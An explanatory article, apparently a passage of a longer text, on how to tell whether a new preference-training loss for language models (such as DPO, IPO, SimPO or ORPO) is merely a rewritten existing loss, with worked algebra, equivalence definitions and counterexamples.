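# Telling a rewritten loss function from a new one in machine learning

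## What a loss function contains and why rewritten losses are hard to spot

A loss function is a formula that scores a model's behaviour on training data with a single number, where lower is better. Training changes the model to reduce that number. After a language model's initial training on bulk text, developers use further losses to make it follow instructions, match human preferences or solve problems with checkable answers, and since 2023 researchers have proposed many new losses for these purposes. Some of these change what a model learns, but others can be shown, with a page of algebra, to be existing losses with different symbols and a different explanation of where they come from. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what a loss contains.

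### Loss, gradient and training step

A language model has parameters $\theta$, usually billions of adjustable numbers. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Researchers write this probability as $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ and call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition. Most losses use the logarithm, $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, because it is a sum over tokens, which is easier to handle than a product of many small numbers.

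The gradient of a loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, lists how much the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. In one training step the computer draws a batch of examples, calculates the loss and its gradient, and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The value of the loss appears nowhere in this update. Add 7 to a loss and training does not change at all. Double the loss, halve the learning rate, and again nothing changes. Two research groups could publish formulas that differ in both respects, plot loss curves at different heights, and be running the same procedure.

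### Three kinds of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. The loss for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which has no explicit term for bad answers. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the whole answer has probability 0.1 and the loss is 2.30.

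Preference-based training starts from pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). Many methods then assume the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which every response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the difference in reward fixes the odds of the choice:

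$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the two responses, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the chance.

The older way of using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model to the annotators' choices and then train the policy to earn high reward without straying far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the objective as

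$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference policy, is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken after SFT. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the current policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalized. Without this penalty, the policy could move to responses on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

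Maximising that objective raises a difficulty. The average runs over text that the model itself generates, and generation is a series of discrete choices through which ordinary differentiation does not work. Reinforcement learning gets round this by sampling responses, scoring them and reweighting them. The basic policy gradient, as Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, writes it, is

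$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\hat{A}(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big], \qquad \hat{A}(y) = r(y) - b(x)$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\hat{A}$ the advantage and $b(x)$ a baseline, for example the mean reward. Suppose a model samples four answers to an arithmetic question and one is right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and the mean of 0.25 as baseline, the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. A training step then pushes the first towards higher probability and the others towards lower. No reward model is necessary if a program can check the answers.

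### A DPO loss worked by hand

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without both the reward model and the sampling during training. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

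averaged over the pairs. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is the score of one response, and their difference is the margin, $\Delta$.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, for one pair, the preferred response has log-probability −20 under the current policy and −22 under the reference, while the rejected response has −31 and −28. The log-ratios are +2 and −3. Multiplying them by $\beta$ gives scores of 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$, the loss is $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$. When training began, the policy and reference were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was $\log 2 = 0.693$. The lower loss shows that the policy has made some progress on this pair.

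If both of the policy's log-probabilities now fall by 5, to −25 and −36, each response becomes about 150 times less probable, but the loss is still 0.474 because it depends only on the margin. Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that the loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one drops faster. Researchers call this kind of loss pairwise. A pointwise loss also depends on each score by itself, so it would differ between the original and the lowered log-probabilities.

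The gradient explains why so many losses resemble each other. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues show that a training step raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)$, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, which in the example is 0.1 × 0.378, or about 0.038. SFT gives the provided answer a weight of 1, and the policy gradient weights each sampled response by its advantage. All three updates are weighted sums of the same term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. By the chain rule, the same is true of any loss that depends on the model only through the log-probabilities of whole responses. A new loss of this type can train the model differently from an old one only by including different responses or weighting them differently, however different its formula looks or however unusual its derivation is.

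### Three things called reparameterisation

Critics often call a new loss "just a reparameterisation" of an old one. The word "reparameterisation" covers three different relations between losses, and the criticism is fairer for some than for others.

Rearranging a loss algebraically doesn't change the function. Lambert's four-line implementation of DPO subtracts the policy's two log-probabilities (−20 + 31 = 11), then the reference's two (−22 + 28 = 6), and multiplies the difference, 5, by $\beta$. It never computes the ratio of policy to reference for a single response, but the margin is again 0.5, and the two versions would agree on every other pair too. Apart from rounding error, nobody could tell from the trained model which version the programmer had used.

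Renaming or rescaling the settings also preserves the family of functions, but the same value of a setting then has a different effect. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, replaces the logistic curve with a squared distance from a target. In the formulas below, $\rho$ is the difference of log-ratios before multiplication by $\beta$, and $\rho = 5$ in the worked example. Lambert gives the IPO loss as $(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, gives it as $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, Lambert's version has its minimum at $\rho = 5$, so the example pair has zero loss and contributes no gradient. The survey's version has its minimum at $\rho = 10$, so the same pair has a loss of 0.25 and training continues to increase $\rho$.

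The two formulas are nevertheless the same method. When the survey's $\beta$ is twice Lambert's, the two losses reach their minimum at the same $\rho$, since $(0.2\rho - 1)^2 = 0.04\,(\rho - 5)^2$. A learning rate 25 times as large cancels the remaining factor of 0.04, at least under the plain update rule above. A rule for translating settings in this way is called a hyperparameter map. Someone who compared the two versions without this map, at equal $\beta$, would measure a difference in performance and might well publish it. The same mistake is possible with the hinge loss, where $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the margin setting, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library.

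Expressing an objective in another variable is a larger change. Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by writing the reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it, which converts a loss over reward functions into a loss over policies. They call the step both a "change of variables" and a "reparameterization". Under the Bradley-Terry assumption and some mild conditions, it preserves the optimal policy but changes the training procedure. An RLHF run generates text and uses a reward model throughout, while a DPO run does neither. Raheja and Pochhi also point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. So it is correct to call DPO a reparameterization of RLHF, but it would be badly misleading to infer that they are the same algorithm. Lambert credits the change with making preference training accessible to open-source groups that had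 been struggling to reproduce RLHF.

### A crowded field

Many losses are candidates for this kind of scrutiny. Raheja and Pochhi draw on more than 50 papers and describe a "proliferation of alternatives" that has left practitioners without clear guidance. The 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues sorts dozens of named DPO variants by data, learning framework, constraint and model property. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 post-training algorithms in a single codebase, including 20 in a comparison of DPO and its variants. Two named losses can differ very little in code. EasyDeL, another training library, offers twelve named losses as values of one setting in its DPO trainer, and Lambert remarks that a variant is often a one-line change. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, propose two more losses, P²O and PKTO, and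 report that these match or exceed DPO and an earlier variant, KTO.

Names, derivations and published gains are all poor guides to whether two losses differ. In the 2025 survey, "GRPO" stands for both a preference loss that protects the worst-served group of annotators and an unrelated reinforcement-learning method, and "CPO" also has two meanings. Gaikwad opens by comparing DPO, which was derived from a reward model, with SPPO, which was derived from a two-player game. Nobody can tell from these starting points whether the final losses differ. Published gains don't settle the question because, as Li complains, each group tests its algorithm on its own choice of base model, dataset and benchmark.

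In such a field, a renamed loss can be mistaken for a new one. Li's results give grounds for suspicion, though similar scores are only weak evidence that losses are identical. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, none of the variants beat plain DPO by a statistically significant amount on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a smaller, preliminary test on generating Amazon reviews, in which four alternatives, including IPO and KTO, also failed to beat DPO consistently. But Li trained each variant only five times, and ORPO averaged 4.1 points above DPO without passing the strict significance threshold that so many simultaneous comparisons require. Two quite different losses can also reach the same score on an easy or insensitive benchmark.

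A real change to a loss can also be mistaken for a change of notation. SimPO looks like a small edit of DPO that drops the reference policy, divides each log-probability by the response length and subtracts a constant from the margin. In Li's experiments, it scored 11.5 points below DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and about 2 points above it at 7 billion. The 7-billion result rests on very few runs, but the gap at the smaller scale is too large to attribute to chance. Li also found that online reinforcement learning scored 8.9 points above DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and interprets this as partly contradicting a theoretical result that equates GRPO with DPO. That interpretation is open to doubt because the online method trained on fresh samples and DPO on a fixed set of pairs, so the data differed as well as the loss. Whatever the cause, a developer who took the theoretical result to mean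 that the methods were interchangeable could have chosen DPO and lost those 8.9 points.

Unifying frameworks can lead to this second error. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, states that most losses of the DPO type fit one general form, and *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) presents KTO, BCO and KLDO as special cases of a single objective. Such results are useful, but losses that share a general form can still differ, just as a straight line and a parabola differ though both are polynomials. Raheja and Pochhi place DPO and IPO in one family, as a function $\Psi$ of the margin, with $\Psi(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for DPO and $(\Delta - 1)^2$ for IPO. On a pair whose margin has reached 3, a DPO step increases the margin a little more, while an IPO step reduces it towards 1.

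Whether two losses are equivalent depends on the definition of equivalence. Gaikwad, who placed ten of 33 methods in one class with DPO, counts losses as equivalent when they lead to the same preference orderings and the same optimal decisions. Gaikwad warns that the gradients of equivalent losses can still differ in size and that training can end at different parameter values.

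## Deciding what "the same loss" means

Gaikwad defines equivalence by preference orderings and optimal decisions, but somebody comparing two losses might have another definition in mind. The table lists four definitions, from strictest to loosest. All four allow for a hyperparameter map, since otherwise a change of units would count as a new method.

| Level of equivalence | What agrees | A claim that needs it |
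|---|---|---|
| Same gradient on every batch | The two gradients, up to one constant factor, for any data and any parameters | "Replacing one loss with the other won't change the trained model" |
| Same expected gradient | The gradients averaged over the random sampling of data and responses | "Both methods pursue the same objective, but one is less noisy" |
| Same optimal policy | The policy with the lowest average loss, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy | "The new method solves the problem that the old one was built for" |
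| Same ranking | The order of the responses by score at that optimum | "Both models would pick the same response from a list" |

Each level implies the one below it, but not the one above. If two gradients agree on every batch, so do their averages. If the averages agree at every setting of the parameters, the two average losses differ by at most a factor and an added constant, so they have the same minimum. A policy and the reference together determine every score, and therefore the order of the scores. A proof of equality at one level also holds at every looser level, and a counterexample also rules out equality at every stricter one.

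### Equal on every batch

The two IPO formulas compared earlier match only after a change of $\beta$. With a target of ½ instead of 1, IPO matches Lambert's version at the same $\beta$:

$$\left(\beta\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \beta^2\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 3$, the left-hand side has a slope of −0.04 in $\rho$, while the squared bracket on the right, without its $\beta^2$ factor, has a slope of −4. The first slope is 0.01 times the second at every $\rho$, and therefore for any batch, so under the plain update rule a learning rate 100 times smaller compensates for dropping the $\beta^2$.

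The factor must not vary during training or between examples. If it varied between prompts, some prompts would count for more than others. Here it does vary with $\beta$, which affects tuning. Moving from $\beta = 0.1$ to $\beta = 0.5$ at a fixed learning rate changes the step size 25 times more in one version than in the other, so the best value of $\beta$ may well differ between the two.

The learning rate can absorb the factor only while the loss has a single term. Developers often add an SFT loss, $S$, with a weight $\lambda$, to keep the preferred responses probable. Then

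$$\left(\beta\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \lambda S = \beta^2\left[\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta^2}\, S\right]$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 1 in the first version corresponds to a weight of 100 in the second. Copying $\lambda = 1$ from the first to the second therefore makes the SFT term a hundred times weaker relative to the preference term, and changing the learning rate can't correct this. Extra terms also limit published equivalences. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) identifies SLiC, another preference method, with the hinge loss, but notes that it omits the original SLiC's supervised component, so the result covers only the preference part.

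If two losses are equal on every batch and the experimenter has translated all the settings, a difference in benchmark scores can only come from chance, rounding or a bug.

### Equal on average

Two methods that use sampling can give different gradients on every batch and still agree on average. This is usually because probabilities add up to 1, which makes the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ average to zero over responses sampled from the policy itself. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward therefore doesn't change the expected policy gradient. Suppose the baseline is 0.25 in the earlier arithmetic example and all four sampled answers are wrong. Without the baseline, every advantage is 0 and the model doesn't change, while with it every advantage is −0.25 and the step lowers the probability of all four answers. Over many batches the two versions have the same average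 gradient, but one may need far more samples than the other to estimate it accurately.

Tang and colleagues prove a less obvious case. The loss is half the squared difference between the policy-to-reference log-ratios of two responses drawn from the current policy. Its expected gradient is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. (They state that the two are equal, but their derivation drops a factor of 2, which doesn't matter at this level.) The gradients from a single pair of responses can still be very different. If both responses have a log-ratio of 1, the difference is zero and the squared loss has no gradient, while the direct estimate of the KL gradient would lower both probabilities.

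This equality depends on where the responses come from. The proof fails for DPO and its relatives because they train on a stored dataset. Tang and colleagues constructed a small example that uses mixtures of three bell curves instead of language models. In it, the squared loss has several local minima far from the point where the KL divergence is zero. In their training runs on a summarisation task, the two quantities rose together while the policy was close to the reference, but the relation weakened as the policy moved away. So anyone making a claim about expected gradients has to say which distribution the samples come from.

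### Equal rankings with different policies

Suppose that many annotators compare responses $a$ and $b$, and 70% of them choose $a$. Let $\Delta$ be the score of $a$ minus the score of $b$. For a pairwise loss $f$, the average loss is

$$C(\Delta) = 0.7\, f(\Delta) + 0.3\, f(-\Delta)$$

because the 30% who chose $b$ see the margin with its sign reversed. The best margin depends on $f$:

| Loss | $f(\Delta)$ | Best margin at 70% | Best margin at 90% |
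|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ | 0.847 | 2.197 |
| Exponential | $e^{-\Delta}$ | 0.424 | 1.099 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(\Delta-1)^2$ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0, 1-\Delta)$ | 1 | 1 |

For the logistic loss, the slope of $C$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.7$, which is zero at $\Delta = \log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$. For the squared loss, it is $2(\Delta - 0.4)$, which is zero at $\Delta = 0.4$. For the hinge loss, it is −0.4 up to $\Delta = 1$ and +0.3 beyond it, so the minimum is at $\Delta = 1$. All three minima are at positive margins, so all three losses rank $a$ above $b$.

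The two losses agree on little else. At $\Delta = 0.6$ the logistic slope is −0.054 and the squared slope is +0.4, so from the same starting point and on the same labels, DPO would increase the margin and IPO would reduce it. A hyperparameter map can't remove the difference. Raising the squared optimum to the logistic one would require multiplying the margin by 2.12 for the 70% pair and 2.75 for the 90% pair, but a dataset that contains both kinds of pair has only one $\beta$.

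The exponential loss is different, since its best margin is exactly half the logistic one at both rates. In fact this holds at every rate, and a short calculation shows why. If a fraction $\eta$ of annotators prefer $a$ and $f$ is smooth, the slope of the average loss is zero when

$$\frac{1-\eta}{\eta} = \frac{f'(\Delta)}{f'(-\Delta)}$$

The ratio on the right determines the best margin for every $\eta$. It is $e^{-\Delta}$ for the logistic loss and $e^{-2\Delta}$ for the exponential, so halving $\beta$ in the exponential version gives DPO's optimum. Tang and colleagues list two more losses that had no counterpart among preference methods. The Savage loss, $1/(1+e^{\Delta})^2$, also has the ratio $e^{-\Delta}$. The truncated squared loss is zero above $\Delta = 1$, and below that it has the same ratio as the squared loss, $(1-\Delta)/(1+\Delta)$. All six losses in their list rank $a$ and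 $b$ identically, but after adjusting $\beta$ they have only three different optima: one for the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, one for the two squared losses, and one for the hinge.

Losses that share an optimum can still train models quite differently. Suppose a mislabelled pair has a margin of −4 in DPO's units. Compared with the start of training, when the margin was zero, the pair's weight in the gradient is about twice as large under the logistic loss, 7.4 times as large under the exponential loss and 0.14 times as large under the Savage loss. On a noisy dataset of ordinary size, the three losses could easily produce different models.

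### When the optimum is out of reach

A claim about the optimal policy assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy, and it may not hold if either assumption fails. With such a model, every prompt is a separate problem, so a developer could weight some prompts three times as heavily as others without changing the optimum. But suppose a limited model has to give the same margin to two pairs, one with a 70% preference and the other with 90%. With equal weights, the logistic loss has its minimum at 1.386, the log-odds of 80%. If the 90% pair counts three times, the minimum moves to 1.735. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) makes a similar point about transforms of the pass probability, which share an optimum if the model is expressive enough but may train differently.

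Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every observed preference rate is 100% or 0%. At 100%, the logistic loss is minimized by an infinite margin, while the squared loss is minimized by a margin of 1. Tang and colleagues tested this with three responses and no conflicting labels. With the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the trained policy always gave the best response, even at $\beta = 1$, so it did not stay close to the reference policy as intended. The other three losses kept it closer.

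"Equivalent to RLHF" is also a claim at this level, and two losses can both be equivalent to RLHF without being equivalent to each other. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises a preference loss $f$ is also the best RLHF policy for a reward model trained with the same $f$. DPO therefore matches RLHF with a reward model trained with logistic loss, while IPO matches RLHF with one trained with squared loss. The policies differ because the reward models do.

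In Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the different losses still gave similar curves of quality against KL divergence, once $\beta$ had the right value for each. In one set of runs, the two squared losses did best at a $\beta$ of about 1, and the others mostly at about 10. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because Tang and colleagues show that every smooth loss in the family behaves like the squared loss near a margin of zero, with a $\beta$ that depends on its slope and curvature there. For the logistic loss, this approximation doubles the squared-loss margins, giving 0.8 and 1.6 instead of the true 0.847 and 2.197, so it is good for mild preferences but poor for strong ones. The experiments are evidence that the choice among these losses mattered little for one summarisation task and fairly small models, but I wouldn't assume the same for policies far from their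 reference.

### What calibration guarantees

The losses agree on ranking because they are substitutes for the same measure of error. Predicting which of two responses an annotator chose is a binary classification problem, and the natural measure of error is the number of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. That count can't be used for training because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so classifiers are trained to minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when minimising the surrogate also minimises the number of errors.

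Their condition is classification calibration. A loss is calibrated if, for every preference rate other than 50%, the lowest achievable average loss is strictly higher when the margin must be zero or have the wrong sign. With the exponential loss and a 70% preference, the lowest average loss is 0.917, and it rises to 1 if the margin must be zero or negative. It also rises at every other rate except 50%, so the exponential loss is calibrated.

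Bartlett and colleagues prove that driving a calibrated loss to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum, whatever the distribution of the data, and that no uncalibrated loss has this property. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The logistic, exponential, squared and hinge losses all meet this condition. One of the paper's counterexamples shows that a convex loss can decrease everywhere and still be uncalibrated. The function equals $e^{-2\Delta}$ for $\Delta \le 0$ and $e^{-\Delta}$ for $\Delta > 0$, so it has a corner at zero. With a 60% majority for $a$, the margin that minimizes this loss is exactly 0, so the majority has no effect on the ranking.

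The theory also limits the error rate before training reaches the optimum. If the average loss is still 0.01 above its minimum, the error rate is at most 0.01 above the best possible for the hinge loss, 0.1 above for the squared loss, and about 0.14 above for the exponential loss. These are worst cases, but they show that losses that agree at the optimum can have quite different guarantees before training reaches it.

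Bartlett and colleagues let the classifier be any function of its input, which here is a pair of responses. This assumption doesn't transfer well to language models, because a policy gives each response a single score and the margins are differences between those scores. Tang and colleagues accordingly state the result for models that judge a pair jointly and only conjecture that some of it holds for single scores. With single scores, the result can fail. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ in 60% of comparisons, $a$ beats $c$ in 60%, and $b$ beats $c$ in 95%, with all three pairs equally common. The squared loss has its minimum at scores of 0.13 for $a$, 0.23 for $b$ and −0.37 for $c$. This puts $b$ above $a$, although most annotators preferred $a$. The logistic and exponential losses make the same reversal, and the hinge loss produces a tie. If the preference rates don't fit a model such as Bradley-Terry,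 calibrated losses can produce different rankings.

### Why ranking is too coarse for a sampler

A classifier uses only the sign of the margin, but a language model samples its answers, so the size of the margin also affects what users see. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the only two responses, the reference gives them equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. With a 70% preference for $a$, the optimal policy produces $a$ 70% of the time under the logistic loss, 60% under the squared loss and 73% under the hinge. With a 90% preference, the figures are 90%, 69% and 73%. The hinge policy is the same in both cases because its best margin doesn't depend on the size of the majority.

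Smaller values of $\beta$ magnify the differences. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a 70% preference, $b$ appears about once in 4,800 samples under the logistic loss, once in 56 under the squared loss and once in 22,000 under the hinge loss. That difference would matter a great deal to a developer if $b$ were a harmful answer, but a test of ranking accuracy wouldn't detect it.

The ranking by score can also differ from the ranking by probability. If $\beta$ is still 0.1 but the reference favours $b$ by 1,000 to 1, both optimal policies score $a$ above $b$. The logistic optimum multiplies the odds of $a$ by about 4,800, which makes $a$ the more likely answer. The squared optimum multiplies them by only 55, so $b$ remains about 18 times as likely as $a$.

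A finer criterion than calibration is whether one can recover the preference rate from the best margin. One can with the logistic, exponential and squared losses, where $\eta$ equals $\sigma(\Delta)$, $\sigma(2\Delta)$ and $(1+\Delta)/2$ respectively, but not with the hinge loss. This makes the first three almost interchangeable for a classifier, because the user can convert the margin into a probability afterwards. A language model has no such conversion step. It samples in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{\mathrm{score}/\beta}$ whatever loss produced the score, so being able to recover the preference rate from the margin doesn't improve its output.

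Ranking is enough for some purposes, such as choosing the best of several candidate answers or filtering a dataset. Gaikwad defines equivalence at this level, but the published results don't quite match the definition. Under the written definition, only the scores matter, so DPO, IPO and a hinge loss on the same scores would count as one method. The program that sorts the losses also compares the function applied to the margin, and it puts DPO, IPO and SLiC in three separate classes. Its test for equivalence is therefore stricter than the definition.

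An appendix to the same paper goes too far in the other direction, claiming that two objectives' gradients always have the same sign if they share their scores and both apply a strictly monotone function to the margin. This is true for a single label, but with the 70/30 labels and $\Delta = 0.6$, the logistic slope is −0.054 and the exponential slope is +0.162. Conflicting labels contribute gradients of opposite sign, so the sign of the total depends on their relative sizes, which differ between the two losses.

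### Special cases and equality

A loss $A$ is a special case of a loss $B$ if some setting of $B$ reproduces $A$. The two are equal only if every setting of $B$ also has a counterpart in $A$. Authors usually prove the first relation, which is easy to mistake for the second.

Suppose somebody proposes the loss $-\log\sigma(\gamma\beta\rho)$, where $\gamma$ is a new setting. DPO is the special case $\gamma = 1$. But only the product $\gamma\beta$ affects the loss, so DPO with a different $\beta$ reproduces every other case, and the proposal adds nothing. Now suppose the proposal is $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho - m)$, which subtracts a constant from the margin, as SimPO does. DPO is again a special case, at $m = 0$. At $m = 1$, the best value of $\beta\rho$ is 1.431 for a 70% preference and 3.098 for a 90% preference. These are 1.69 and 1.41 times the DPO values, so no single change of $\beta$ can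 produce both, and this loss contains something new.

The broader a family of losses is, the less we learn from knowing that a loss belongs to it. Gaikwad builds losses from three operations: adding a term for each response, multiplying the margin by a weight, and applying a function to the result. According to the paper, any pairwise loss based on a margin fits this description. If a new loss fits, we learn only that it is pairwise, which was probably obvious from its formula. Tang and colleagues' family, $f(\beta\rho)$ with a free choice of $f$, is narrower, but it still includes losses as different as DPO and IPO.

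Such a family is valuable because one can prove results about all its members at once, such as the match between each preference loss and its own reward model. Showing that two members are the same requires fixing $f$ in both losses and finding a map between their remaining settings that works in both directions.

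## Reducing losses to a standard form and finding counterexamples

Finding a map between the settings of two losses requires knowing which parts of their formulas correspond. Authors group the same parts in different ways, so it helps to rewrite both losses in one layout, which takes only algebra. If every part then matches, the losses are the same. Any part that doesn't match is a place to look for a witness, meaning a numerical case on which the two losses disagree.

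### Taking a loss apart by hand

To reduce a loss to a standard form, we start with the loss on one training example and replace every symbol with its definition until only log-probabilities and constants remain. We then separate seven parts: the source of the data, the score of each response, the comparison between scores, the link (the function that turns a margin into a loss value), any weight on the example, any added regulariser, and the rule for averaging over tokens, responses and prompts.

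The table does this for DPO, SimPO and ORPO. ORPO combines preference training with SFT. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for SimPO and ORPO. Both use a length-normalised probability $p$, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities.

| Part | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Stored preference pairs | Stored preference pairs | Stored preference pairs |
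| Score | $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | $\beta\log p$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
| Comparison | Margin | Margin minus a constant $\gamma$ | Margin |
| Link | Logistic | Logistic | Logistic |
| Weight | 1 | 1 | $\lambda$ |
| Regulariser | None outside the score | None | SFT loss, $-\log p$ of the preferred response |
| Averaging | Mean over pairs | Mean over pairs | Mean over pairs |

Next, delete every term that doesn't contain $\theta$, match the settings and compare the parts one at a time. Suppose a paper proposes a "contrastive loss with a reference anchor":

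$$L = -\tau \log \frac{u_w^{1/\tau}}{u_w^{1/\tau} + u_l^{1/\tau}} \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x), \qquad u = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

It has two new settings and looks nothing like DPO. But the second term contains only the reference policy, which is frozen, so it has no gradient and anchors nothing. In the first term, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $u_w^{1/\tau}$ gives $1/(1 + (u_l/u_w)^{1/\tau})$. Since $\log(u_w/u_l)$ is the difference of log-ratios $\rho$, this is $\sigma(\rho/\tau)$, and the whole term is

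$$-\tau \log \sigma(\rho/\tau)$$

With $\beta = 1/\tau$, this is DPO's loss divided by $\beta$. On the pair from the worked DPO example, where $\rho = 5$, the proposal at $\tau = 10$ has a loss of 4.74 and a gradient weight of 0.378, while DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ has a loss of 0.474 and a gradient weight of 0.038. The ratio is ten on every pair, so under the plain update rule the two training runs are identical if the proposal uses a tenth of DPO's learning rate. If the second term had $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, however, it would be an SFT loss, and the proposal would be DPO with a regulariser rather than a rescaled DPO loss.

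The position of a factor matters as much as its size. A factor of 2 gives $-\log\sigma(2\Delta)$ inside the link and $-2\log\sigma(\Delta)$ outside it. Both losses have a slope of −1 at $\Delta = 0$, so they begin training in the same way. At $\Delta = 1$ the slopes are −0.238 and −0.538, because the factor inside the link makes the loss flatten out sooner. Position also matters when dividing by response length. SimPO divides inside the link, which changes the score, whereas dividing the finished loss by a length would leave the margin unchanged and only change the pair's weight in the average.

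Two people can also fill in the table differently for the same loss. SimPO's $\gamma$ appears above under the comparison, but it could equally go in the link, as $\log(1 + e^{\gamma - \Delta})$. Zhao and colleagues put it in the reference policy. They rewrite SimPO as length-normalised DPO with a hypothetical reference $\pi_\gamma$, under which the preferred response of every pair is more probable than the rejected one by a fixed factor, after length normalisation. They give the factor as $e^\gamma$, but the two formulas agree only if it is $e^{\gamma/\beta}$. At $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, their version would subtract 2 from the margin, while SimPO subtracts 1.

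Such a reference policy doesn't always exist. Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, use the same device and note that it fails if the dataset contains a transitive triple. Suppose annotators preferred $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $a$ to $c$. If the factor is $e$ for each of the first two pairs, it must be $e^2$ for the third, so no single policy can have the same factor for all three. SimPO, however, subtracts the same $\gamma$ from every margin. The rewriting is therefore exact only on datasets for which such a policy exists, and is otherwise an analogy.

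### Proving a difference with two pairs

Two losses can have different entries in the table and still be equivalent, so proving that they differ requires a counterexample. A good way to find one is to look for two cases that one loss treats the same and the other treats differently.

SimPO and ORPO have different scores. Take $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ in SimPO, and consider one pair of responses with length-normalised probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and another with 0.9 and 0.45. The preferred response is twice as probable as the rejected one in both pairs, so both have a SimPO margin of $\log 2 = 0.693$. ORPO compares odds instead. Its margin for the 0.6/0.3 pair is

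$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \log\frac{0.3}{0.7} = 1.253$$

and for the 0.9/0.45 pair it is 2.398. No link and no choice of settings can turn one SimPO margin into two different ORPO margins. A different $\beta$ or $\gamma$ would change both SimPO margins equally.

A counterexample should be checked to make sure it can occur. Two different one-token answers to the same prompt can't have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45, since these add up to more than 1. But if both answers have ten tokens, with per-token probabilities of 0.9 in one and 0.45 in the other, the probabilities of the whole answers are about 0.35 and 0.0003, which is possible.

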